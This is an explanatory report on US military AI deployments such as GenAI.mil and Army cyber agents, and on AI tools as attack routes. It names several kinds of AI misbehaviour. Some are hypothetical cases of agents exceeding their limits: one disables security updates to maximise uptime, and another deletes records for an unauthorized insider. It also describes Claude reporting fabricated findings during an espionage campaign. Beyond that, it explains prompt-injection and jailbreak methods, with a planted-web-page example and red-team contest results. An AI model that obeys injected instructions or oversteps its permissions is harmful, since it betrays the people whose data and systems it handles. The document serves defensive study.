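# AI tools as a route of attack on defence and intelligence networks, and why security is treated as a precondition for using them

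## Military and intelligence networks and the AI tools they now run

The armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States keep their sensitive information on private computer networks, and since December 2025 they have been rapidly adding commercial artificial intelligence to them. Some of it is generative AI, which produces text, code or images for a person to use. Some consists of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, data and memory so that they can carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. The government's cyber security agencies warn that each such tool gives an adversary new ways to get into a network and to take data out of it. Some conclude that security must come before deployment, while others hold that waiting is the greater danger. Much of the dispute depends on which network a tool runs on, what it can read there and what it can do.

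### How the networks are divided

The US Department of Defense runs three main networks, which it separates by the sensitivity of their information. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic. SIPRNet, which the State Department also uses, carries information up to the secret level. JWICS carries top-secret information and mainly serves the intelligence agencies. Under US rules, information is secret if its disclosure could seriously damage national security, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The present administration calls the department the Department of War, though officially changing the name would require an act of Congress, as Vincent points out in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

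NIPRNet is unclassified but still carries sensitive information. DoD's *DISN Connection Process Guide*, the manual for connecting systems to these networks, calls it the Sensitive but Unclassified IP Data Service. Much of that sensitive information is controlled unclassified information (CUI), government information that is not classified but still carries restrictions on its handling and release, such as export-controlled technical drawings.

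Access is also restricted within the classified networks. A top-secret clearance makes a person eligible to see top-secret material, but some of that material is held in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, and some belongs to special access programs with even tighter rules. Under the need-to-know rule, even approved readers should see only what their jobs require. These restrictions are needed because in most of the publicly known compromises of JWICS, the leaker had legitimate access to the system.

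All of these barriers depend on classification labels, which are often wrong. Software that uses a label to decide who may see a document will repeat any mistake in the label. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* summarises an Air Force notice of August 2026 that attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to outdated programs, and put the paper backlog at about 140 million pages. In October the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot of AI tools to help with classification, with a first limited version due within 180 days.

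Separation from the internet is also incomplete. NIPRNet reaches the public internet through gateways that the department controls. SIPRNet and JWICS have no ordinary connection to it. Their traffic is encrypted, and data passes between classification levels through guarded transfer points or on approved media that someone carries across. Software updates, reports and the files that make up an AI model still come in from outside.

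When the department rents computing from commercial cloud companies, it adds another scale, the impact level. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (DISA is the Defense Information Systems Agency, the part of the department that writes its security rules for cloud services) defines the level by the sensitivity of the information together with the harm that would follow from losing control of it. Three levels matter here:

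- Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest for unclassified information, and covers CUI.
- IL6 covers information up to secret. The provider must set aside dedicated infrastructure for it, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*.
- IL7 is the name officials use for environments above secret. There is little public documentation of it. When DISA released its guide in 2015, it left everything above secret to other policies.

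According to the cloud-security company Second Front, a physical gateway connects the department's networks, NIPRNet or SIPRNet, to the commercial clouds where the department rents machines.

Before a system can run on a government network, it needs an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision that its risk is acceptable. For cloud services the process has two stages. DISA reviews the provider and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization for a given impact level. The organisation that wants to use the service then assesses its own system and makes the final decision. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says this second stage is shorter because the provisional authorization can be reused. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-2026 that an ATO can still take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date; Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*,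 reports that the department is piloting AI agents to write some of the paperwork.

An authorization to operate (ATO) means that an official has accepted the risk of running a system, not necessarily that the official found the risk to be small.

### How the tools work

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. What it learned is stored in a fixed set of numbers called weights. Its only other information comes from the context window, which is the text it reads at one time. The context window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents in a single stream.

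A model's weights contain nothing about last week's policy memo, so most workplace systems add retrieval, which fetches documents from a store and places them in the context window for the model to use in its answer. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, is a simple example. When a recruiter asks which waiver an applicant needs, the software searches a curated collection of approved Army guidance, and the model composes a reply from the results. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that the Army built the chatbot in under three months. GAMECHANGER, the department's search engine for its own policies, is a much larger example. The department (2026) began moving GAMECHANGER's data into its main AI platform in June 2026.

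Memory works in a similar way. The software around the model, not the model itself, saves chat histories, uploaded files or notes, and copies the relevant parts back into the context window when the user returns.

A tool is a piece of software, such as a search function or an email program, that lets a model do more than write. The model calls the tool by producing a request in a set format. The surrounding program carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model uses it to choose the next step. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering, an agent repeats this loop many times, and the person who gave it the task may see only the beginning and the end. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) gives replying to emails and updating software as examples of what an agent can do on a user's instructions.

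People use the word "agent" loosely. Some of the most popular agents on the Pentagon's platform draft after-action reports for a human to review, much like a chatbot with saved instructions. Others hunt for intruders on live networks. Counts of agents include both kinds.

### GenAI.mil

The department launched GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform, on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model. The platform is for unclassified work, including CUI, at IL5. The department's launch announcement (2025) listed retrieval and "grounding" in Google Search, which checks or supplements answers with web pages, among the platform's features. From launch, a single context window could therefore in principle hold both restricted government documents and text that anyone on the internet might have written.

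About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before GenAI.mil existed, many of them on models built in-house. The platform passed a million users in two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and Stanley put the total at 1.7 million by the end of June 2026, out of a workforce of more than three million. Some of this adoption was compulsory. Military Times reports in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) that the Navy told its commands in January to move to the platform by 30 April, but forbade them to enter personally identifiable or health information.

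Officials give conflicting figures for how much people use GenAI.mil. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that a million and a half people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September his deputy James Mazol said that about half a million used it nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026). Mazol's figure is more believable, because Michael's falls between the totals of everyone who had ever logged in by May (1.3 million) and by late June (1.6 million), so it was probably that total. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) also reports 57 million prompts by May, or about 44 per user in five months. That average is low, and is consistent with a minority of users entering most of the prompts.

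Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's all-time total. Mazol was most likely repeating the June number.

On 10 March Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff with no programming skill create a working agent by describing a task in ordinary language. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* says that these agents can perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be passed between team members. By mid-April, less than five weeks later, staff had built over 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times, Breaking Defense found. That is an average of fewer than eleven runs per agent, and since a popular agent may account for thousands, a great many must have been run only a few times or never.

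The agents have an authorization to operate at Impact Level 5, which a department official told Breaking Defense demonstrates "rigorous security controls". That may well be true of the platform, but a process that can take two years for one system cannot have examined 103,000 agents individually in five weeks. The department has approved an environment where people may build agents, with limits on what those agents can access, and the assurance depends on how good those limits are.

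On 31 August 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot. A former defence official said that preparing such models requires security testing that involves DISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency. Military Times reports that the department intends the models on GenAI.mil for planning, logistics, policy and administration, not combat. The boundary between these uses and combat is not sharp, however. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished the order in six weeks, while a much larger staff normally needs six to nine months.

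### The classified networks

AI reached classified networks earlier, on a smaller scale. Anthropic's Claude met the Pentagon's requirements in late 2024 and for some time was the only large language model publicly known to be running there. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, describing it as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled settings, with no connection to any system that could fire a weapon. The Pentagon ordered its removal in early 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

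On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks, at both IL6 and IL7. Its release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It is unclear from public sources how much of this AI has been deployed. Edwards, citing another outlet, wrote in July that the companies' products were already operating at these levels. In September Mazol described deployment as still to come, saying the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programs.

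General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks. In May 2026 he told staff in an internal email that he had set up a task force to get commercial AI models onto "high-side" networks, which have the highest classification. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which retells a report by Politico, a Cyber Command officer leads the task force and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. Its job is to work out how to deploy the models safely, and to do it faster. The immediate reason for creating it was a new generation of models, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April, that could find security holes in software faster than the best human hackers. Cyber Command's chief AI officer had already told Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*,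 that the command meant to test and deploy the strongest models available, regardless of their politics or country of origin.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's part of the department's networks, provides the clearest public example of agents at work on a military network. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people, to build agents that fill the same work roles as its soldiers, such as data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. By August, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*, 17 agent-based elements were scanning the department's networks every day. The team avoided commercial frontier models, partly to show that the Army could build such tools itself.

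Each agent must pass a job qualification, as a soldier would, before it receives a mission. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that when an agent makes a mistake, staff correct it and send it back for more training. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. He gave no details of the comparison.

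For now a human checks all of this work. A governance board decides, task by task, whether an agent may continue without supervision, and the command expects to reduce supervision as agents prove reliable (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). The Army is also funding Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot in which Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology are to develop a system that detects intruders on Army networks and then acts against them by itself, within limits set by a human operator. The Army's principal cyber advisor, Brandon Pugh, called this "something we haven't done" (MeriTalk, 2026).

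An agent that hunts for intruders has to read widely across a network, and the data it works from can be sensitive. For example, Gabriel Nimbus, the platform on which Army Cyber Command now runs an AI workflow engine and a chat interface, also monitors the activity of the Army's own users, as Garrett explains in *Speed as a Weapon* (2026).

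## What makes an AI tool a route of attack

An AI agent that watches a network for intruders can be manipulated into helping them. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, the office where analysts look for signs of attack. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up reports on known attackers, suggests how serious each alert is and can start standard responses. Without stealing a password or breaking into a server, an adversary plants instructions in material that the assistant will later look up. If the assistant follows them, it may rate a serious intrusion as minor, and no analyst will examine it.

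### Surface, vector, vulnerability and threat

Security specialists would describe this attack with four terms that are easy to mix up.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an adversary can put something in, take something out or change what the system does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term similarly, placing those points on the system's boundary. The assistant's attack surface includes the alert feed, the reports it looks up, the analysts' chat box, the account it logs in with and the responses it can start.

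An attack vector is one route through that surface, in this case the planted text. ISO/IEC 27032, an international standard quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Attack Vector*, defines the term more narrowly as a way to gain access to a computer or network server. The planted text might not meet that definition, since the adversary never logs in to anything. The broader meaning suits AI tools better, because an adversary may need only to change what a tool does.

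A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a vector work. NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as weak software, and the operations centre has both kinds. The model can mistake text in a report for an instruction, and the centre's procedures allow an alert to go unseen by staff if the model rates it low. Fixing either weakness would block this attack.

NIST's *threat* entry defines a threat as any event or circumstance that could damage an organisation through its information systems. This is broader than in everyday speech, where the word usually means an adversary. NIST's *threat source* entry covers both adversaries and situations that might accidentally trigger a vulnerability.

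A vulnerability causes harm only when someone is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it, as IEEE's *Vulnerability* page explains. If the assistant could look up only reports by vetted authors, the model would be just as easy to mislead, but an outsider would have far fewer ways to reach it.

A model can make mistakes without being attacked, as the assistant might if it underrated an alert. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure as a penetration only if an adversary had a feasible path, the testers stated what they assumed about that adversary, and the system observably behaved in a way that defeated its purpose.

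### Target, path, instrument and accident

Warnings about AI and cyber security often run together four different situations.

Sometimes the adversary wants the AI itself. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model where its owner can't monitor it. An adversary may also extract what a model has learned without copying the weights. A column in The Cipher Brief, by a former leader of digital transformation at the CIA, cites a 2020 paper on commercial facial recognition models. Attackers could recover recognisable faces from a model's training data by querying the model in the right way. A similar attack on a military model trained on secret files might reveal some of their contents.

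Other attacks use the AI to reach something else. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. An attacker could use Copilot this way because it already had access to the data.

Attackers can also use AI tools themselves. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

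A human operator chose each target. The group's software then split the work into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude, which mapped the target's systems, searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at several operations per second at its busiest. Claude also made things up, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

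These attacks did not require the victims to use AI. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists Claude Code among the capabilities the group obtained, along with open-source network scanners and password crackers. It records that the group got in through a flaw in an ordinary internet-facing system.

AI can also do harm with no adversary involved. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's running time, which might turn off security updates because installing them means restarting. The missing updates could later help an attacker.

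The claim that AI tools are a major attack vector is that adversaries can use tools the defender has chosen to run as a path to something else. The 2025 espionage campaign is therefore poor evidence for the claim, but it is good evidence that attackers can now work faster and on a larger scale. This increases the danger to every part of a network, including its AI tools. It can also be a reason to adopt AI sooner, and Anthropic concluded that security teams should try using it for tasks such as detecting threats and responding to incidents.

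### Cases on the border

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the defender's work along similar lines into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST drew these as three overlapping circles in its announcement, and some real cases do fall into more than one category.

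An AI tool is a route of attack when the attack uses access that an organisation has given to the tool. EchoLeak was such an attack, because it relied on the access an organisation had given to its own assistant. The 2025 espionage campaign is a less obvious case, because the operators had to deceive Claude about who they were before it would help, so Claude was in a sense a victim too. But the group still had to break into its targets' networks for itself, which makes Claude the instrument it used rather than the route.

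An AI tool can be a route of attack even for someone already inside the network. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and, in the same request, to delete some records. The insider has no authority to delete the records, but the agent has the necessary permissions, so it does both.

Tampering with a model can be an attack on the AI and later become a route of attack on an organisation that uses it. For example, an insider might corrupt the training data, and an organisation might then install the model, which misbehaves as the insider intended.

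Accidents can be hard to tell from attacks. Prompt injection normally means text that makes a model follow an adversary's instructions, but Chhabra and colleagues also apply the term to cases with no adversary, such as a badly worded question that accidentally overrides the developer's instructions. The weakness is the same in both cases, and the record of the agent's actions might be too. Investigators may have to find out who wrote the text and why before they can call an incident an attack.

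### How the surface grows

Each new source an agent can read, or action it can take, adds to its attack surface. The number of possible paths from a source to an action is the number of sources multiplied by the number of actions. A chatbot that reads only what its user types and can only answer on the screen has one input and one output, so it has one such path.

An office agent might read text from six sources: the user's request, incoming email, shared documents, web pages, its saved memory and results from other software. Suppose it can take five actions: reply to the user, send an email, change a file, open a web address and save a note to memory. Text from all six sources goes into the same context window, so without further controls any source could influence any action, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 paths from a source to an action.

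A seventh source would add five more paths. Memory also creates two-stage paths. Text from any of the other five sources could end up in a saved note and, days later, influence any of the four actions besides saving notes, which adds another 5 × 4 = 20 paths. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise warns that every component of an agentic system widens the attack surface.

These numbers measure exposure, meaning how many routes an adversary could try. Risk, as NIST defines it, depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be, so an agent with fewer routes can carry more risk. In an invented example, each of the thirty paths has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying an attack that does 10 units of damage. The expected damage is 30 × 0.0001 × 10 = 0.03 units a year. A simpler agent has only one path, from public email to outgoing email, with a 1 in 10 chance per year of an attack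 that does 100 units of damage. Its expected damage is 10 units a year, over three hundred times as much.

The count also depends on how finely one divides the sources. Email could count as one source or as two, internal and external, and whether it is internal or external matters more than the total. An agent on SIPRNet would have few external paths, however many features it had. GenAI.mil combines restricted documents with Google Search, and that combination deserves more attention than the platform's number of features.

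### Whether AI needs a category of its own

AI tools run on servers, log in with accounts and send traffic over networks, as other software does, so a sceptic might accept all of the above and still see no need to treat AI separately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. The draft by Megas and colleagues likewise adapts an existing NIST framework.

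Much of the evidence supports the sceptic. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* lists faulty authentication among the risks that agents share with other software. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want new tests for AI, but they accept that in many systems the most important route for attackers will still be to compromise ordinary resources such as accounts and servers. If a thief uses a stolen password to read someone's chatbot history, the attack does not depend on how language models work. The tool may still have made the theft more rewarding, since agents tend to collect prompts, internal documents and keys to other services in one place.

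The column in The Cipher Brief takes the opposite view, that leaders go wrong when they apply a traditional security mindset to AI. Yet it also recommends cross-training staff in both fields and bringing AI developers and security teams together, which fits the agencies' advice. The disagreement is over whether the familiar methods are enough, and there are two reasons to doubt that they are.

An AI agent's behaviour varies from run to run, which makes its flaws harder to test for. Most software responds to the same input in the same way, so a tester who finds a flaw can usually reproduce it and then confirm that a repair worked. An agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, partly because of randomness in the model and partly because the rest of its context window has changed, so a clean test result proves less. Suppose a planted instruction has a 1% chance of working on each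 independent attempt. A tester who tries it twenty times has an 82% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.99²⁰). An adversary who sends it three hundred times has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want test reports to state how often an attack works and under what conditions, information that would be missing from an authority to operate based on a single passed test.

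The other, more serious reason is that a language model receives its commands in the same language as its data. Older software has had a related problem called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form on a website and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the contents of the form separately from the command, so that the database never treats them as commands. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it handles everything in its context window as text to continue. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because of this.

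People, like AI models, receive both orders and information in ordinary language, and attackers have exploited that with phishing emails for decades. Some of the precautions organisations take with staff, such as narrow permissions and a second person's approval, also work for AI agents. But an agent can act faster than anyone can monitor it, and text that misleads one copy of a model has a good chance of misleading the others.

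David C advises designers to assume that a model can always be confused, and to limit what the system around it can do when that happens. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

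## Prompt injection: when data is read as instructions

A language model can treat text in a document as an instruction because it receives everything in its context window as one sequence. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number. The model then extends the sequence one token at a time.

Developers label the parts of the input with special tokens, such as a marker that opens the user's turn. They also train the model on many examples in which the right reply carries out the user's request and treats the document as material to work on. After enough training, the model usually keeps the two apart. But the labels are only more tokens in the sequence, and nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in a document from shaping the reply just as the user's request does. Training makes that unlikely for text that resembles the training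 examples, but an adversary can write text that does not resemble them.

Teaching a model to ignore every command in a document would not solve the problem, because users often want the model to follow those commands. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, give the example of an email that lists someone's tasks for the week. If the user asks for a summary, the agent should treat the tasks as information, but it should treat the same tasks as instructions if the user asks it to carry them out.

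Databases are easier to protect because programmers can use parameterised queries to keep untrusted text separate from the command. David C writes that SQL injection is nearly thirty years old, peaked around 2010, and is now rare on websites because safer methods became the default after a decade of breaches. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build generative AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection, and there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query to stop it.

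### A planted web page

Suppose an analyst on an unclassified network asks an AI assistant to summarise the ferry service to a small island. The assistant can only search the web and write on the analyst's screen. It finds the ferry company's page, which correctly lists one sailing every day. Someone has added a line at the foot of the page, in white text on a white background, instructing AI systems to leave Tuesday out of any summary.

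The software that fetches the page passes its text to the model without the colour of the letters. The context window now holds the developer's instructions, the analyst's request, the timetable and the planted line. If the model's training works as intended, it treats the line as strange page content and lists seven sailings. If not, it follows the line as though the analyst had typed it, and the summary lists six. The analyst has no particular reason to open the page and check.

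The timetable is accurate, and a colleague who looked at the page would find nothing wrong with it. This differs from ordinary disinformation, such as a false timetable, which would mislead human readers as well and which analysts have long experience of checking for.

The harm is small because this assistant can do little. If it had an email account, an attacker could use the planted line to tell it to message an outsider. EchoLeak, the 2025 exploit against Microsoft's Copilot, worked roughly this way.

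### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The ferry case is an indirect injection, because the adversary never uses the assistant and only writes something it will read. In a direct injection, the adversary is the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions from the developer or the system. It describes indirect injection as malicious instructions in third-party content that redirect an agent beyond what its user asked for.

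Jailbreaking is an attempt to obtain forbidden answers, such as help with a weapon, by getting past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A prompt injection may call for an ordinary action, such as forwarding a file, that is harmful only because the wrong person wants it done. A model that refuses every dangerous request could therefore still follow an injected instruction. The categories overlap in practice, since a user may override a developer's rules to obtain forbidden content.

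On a military network, who can attack depends on whether the injection is direct or indirect. Direct injection requires an account, so the adversary must be an insider or have stolen someone's login. Indirect injection requires only a way to get text in front of the tool. If the tool searches the internet, the adversary can put that text on a public web page. On a closed network the text has to arrive some other way, perhaps in an imported report, a trouble ticket or a log copied from a compromised machine. The description of a tool can also contain the injected text.

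### Two public contests

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers had separated the direct and indirect forms by 2023, when Greshake and colleagues wrote about the indirect one. AgentDojo (2024), a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, made indirect injection measurable. It gives an agent realistic multi-step tasks and hides an instruction in something a tool returns. It scores separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the planted instruction, so an agent can't do well on both by doing nothing. Researchers still build on AgentDojo, but a fixed set of attacks becomes outdated quickly as developers improve their models and attackers improve their methods.

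Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a month-long contest in spring 2025 that used live attackers instead of a fixed list of attacks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800 by attacking agents running on 22 leading models, in 44 simulated workplaces with simulated tools. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and they eventually got every model to commit every type of misbehaviour on the contest's list.

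Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The averages come from somewhat different scenarios, but the gap appeared in all three categories where participants tried both kinds of attack. It was widest for forbidden actions, such as changing file permissions across a system, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. This is a particular problem for agents, which are designed to act on what they read.

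Gray Swan's 2026 contest covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in 41 scenarios. A participant controlled one piece of content the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

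This figure is not directly comparable with the 27.1% from a year earlier, because the 2026 contest defined success more strictly, counted single attempts instead of sessions, and tested different models. Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, still failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them.

The participants also knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the agent's conversation up to that point, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The contest did not cover attacks over several turns.

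The choice of model made a large difference. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. GenAI.mil launched with a Gemini model, so which version it runs and how quickly the department updates it could matter a good deal. General ability is a poor guide to resistance to injection. Across the 2026 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance (r = −0.31 between score and attack success, too weak to rule out chance), and there was also little connection in the 2025 contest. Cyber Command's plan to deploy the strongest models available will not by itself give it the most resistant ones.

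### Agents that run networks

The contests simulated shops, clinics and software teams. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, July 2026) is closer to the work of Army Cyber Command's agents. In each of its 130 scenarios, an operator gives an agent a task, such as finding out why a link is losing data, along with a ticket, alert, log or chat message. The agent then picks one of six mock tools. Four only look things up, one opens an incident ticket, and one changes the network's configuration.

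Eighty of the scenarios contain an attack. In the weak attacks, the document contains a blunt instruction to the agent to ignore policy. The strong attacks look like office correspondence, with a manager's supposed approval, an urgent notice from a vendor or an emergency update to the procedures. Ten further scenarios contain a change with genuine approval, which a good system should carry out. Shayoni and colleagues ran the scenarios on three small open models and compared several defences.

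| Defence | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Warning repeated after the document | 10.8% | 32.5% | not tested |
| Markers around the document | 8.3% | 28.3% | not tested |
| Second model call to judge the action | 5.0% | 15.0% | not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
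| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without a defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of all attack runs. Warnings helped some models much more than others. With the same warning in the prompt, unsafe actions fell to 3.75% for Llama 3.1 but only to 63.75% for Qwen 2.5. A team that tested the warning on Llama and then switched to Qwen would have greatly underestimated the rate of unsafe actions.

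The check against approval records uses no language model. Before any configuration change, ordinary software looks in a separate system for an approval that matches the tool, the device, the exact change and the time. It does not accept a claim of approval in a ticket. The check's perfect score against attacks was close to guaranteed, because none of the attack scenarios had a genuine approval on file and the rules of the test did not let the attacker forge one. The results for approved changes are more informative. The check let through all 30 runs with an approved change, while a blanket ban on changes blocked every one.

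The 82.5% figure probably overstates the danger for leading models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests injections against AI that generates compliance documents, which are similar to the authorization paperwork that the department is piloting agents to write. Small models from the same three families followed the injected instructions in 84% to 90% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7%. Four kinds of injection succeeded no more than 5% of the time against Sonnet 5, so at least one other kind must have succeeded considerably more often to bring the average to 10.7%.

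Results for small models may still matter to the Army. Task Force Lexington, the team that builds its network agents, avoided commercial frontier models. If it chose small open models instead, its agents could be nearer the more vulnerable end of this range. An agent that hunts for intruders also has to read logs that can contain text written by those intruders.

### What the developers report

Developers publish their own injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and the recent results are much better. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system trained to invent attacks. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and indirect ones 3.77% of the time. A month later OpenAI reported that 0.21% of the indirect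 attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, about one eighteenth of the rate for Sol.

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so they may do especially well against that attacker. The improvement was still substantial on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, where the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

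The success rate of attacks also depends on where the model is working. VentureBeat compares two settings in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A commander deciding whether to let an agent operate a desktop would need the figures for the graphical interface rather than one overall figure for the model.

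Reflection AI, one of the eight companies with agreements to supply AI for the department's classified networks, released its first open model, Beam, with test results for ten competitors. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked runs per model. The attack succeeded in 3.1% of runs for Beam, none for Kimi K3 and 43.4% for Inkling 1T. Every run used the same message template, in which the attacker poses as the user. Reflection AI warns that the scores measure resistance to that one trick and do not cover attackers who adapt, so Kimi K3's zero is weak evidence that it would resist other attacks.

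### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Most of these percentages are for one attempt, and an attacker seldom has to stop at one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at a rate of 0.5% per attempt in the 2026 contest. At that rate, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, a slightly better than even chance in 139, and about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) in 500. An agent that handles outside email could receive 500 messages quickly.

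By the same formula, p would have to be about 1 in 50,000 to keep the chance of any success in 500 attempts below 1%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would have to see roughly 150,000 independent attempts all fail. Shayoni and colleagues had 240 attack runs for each defence, and Reflection had 949 for each model in its AgentDojo test.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

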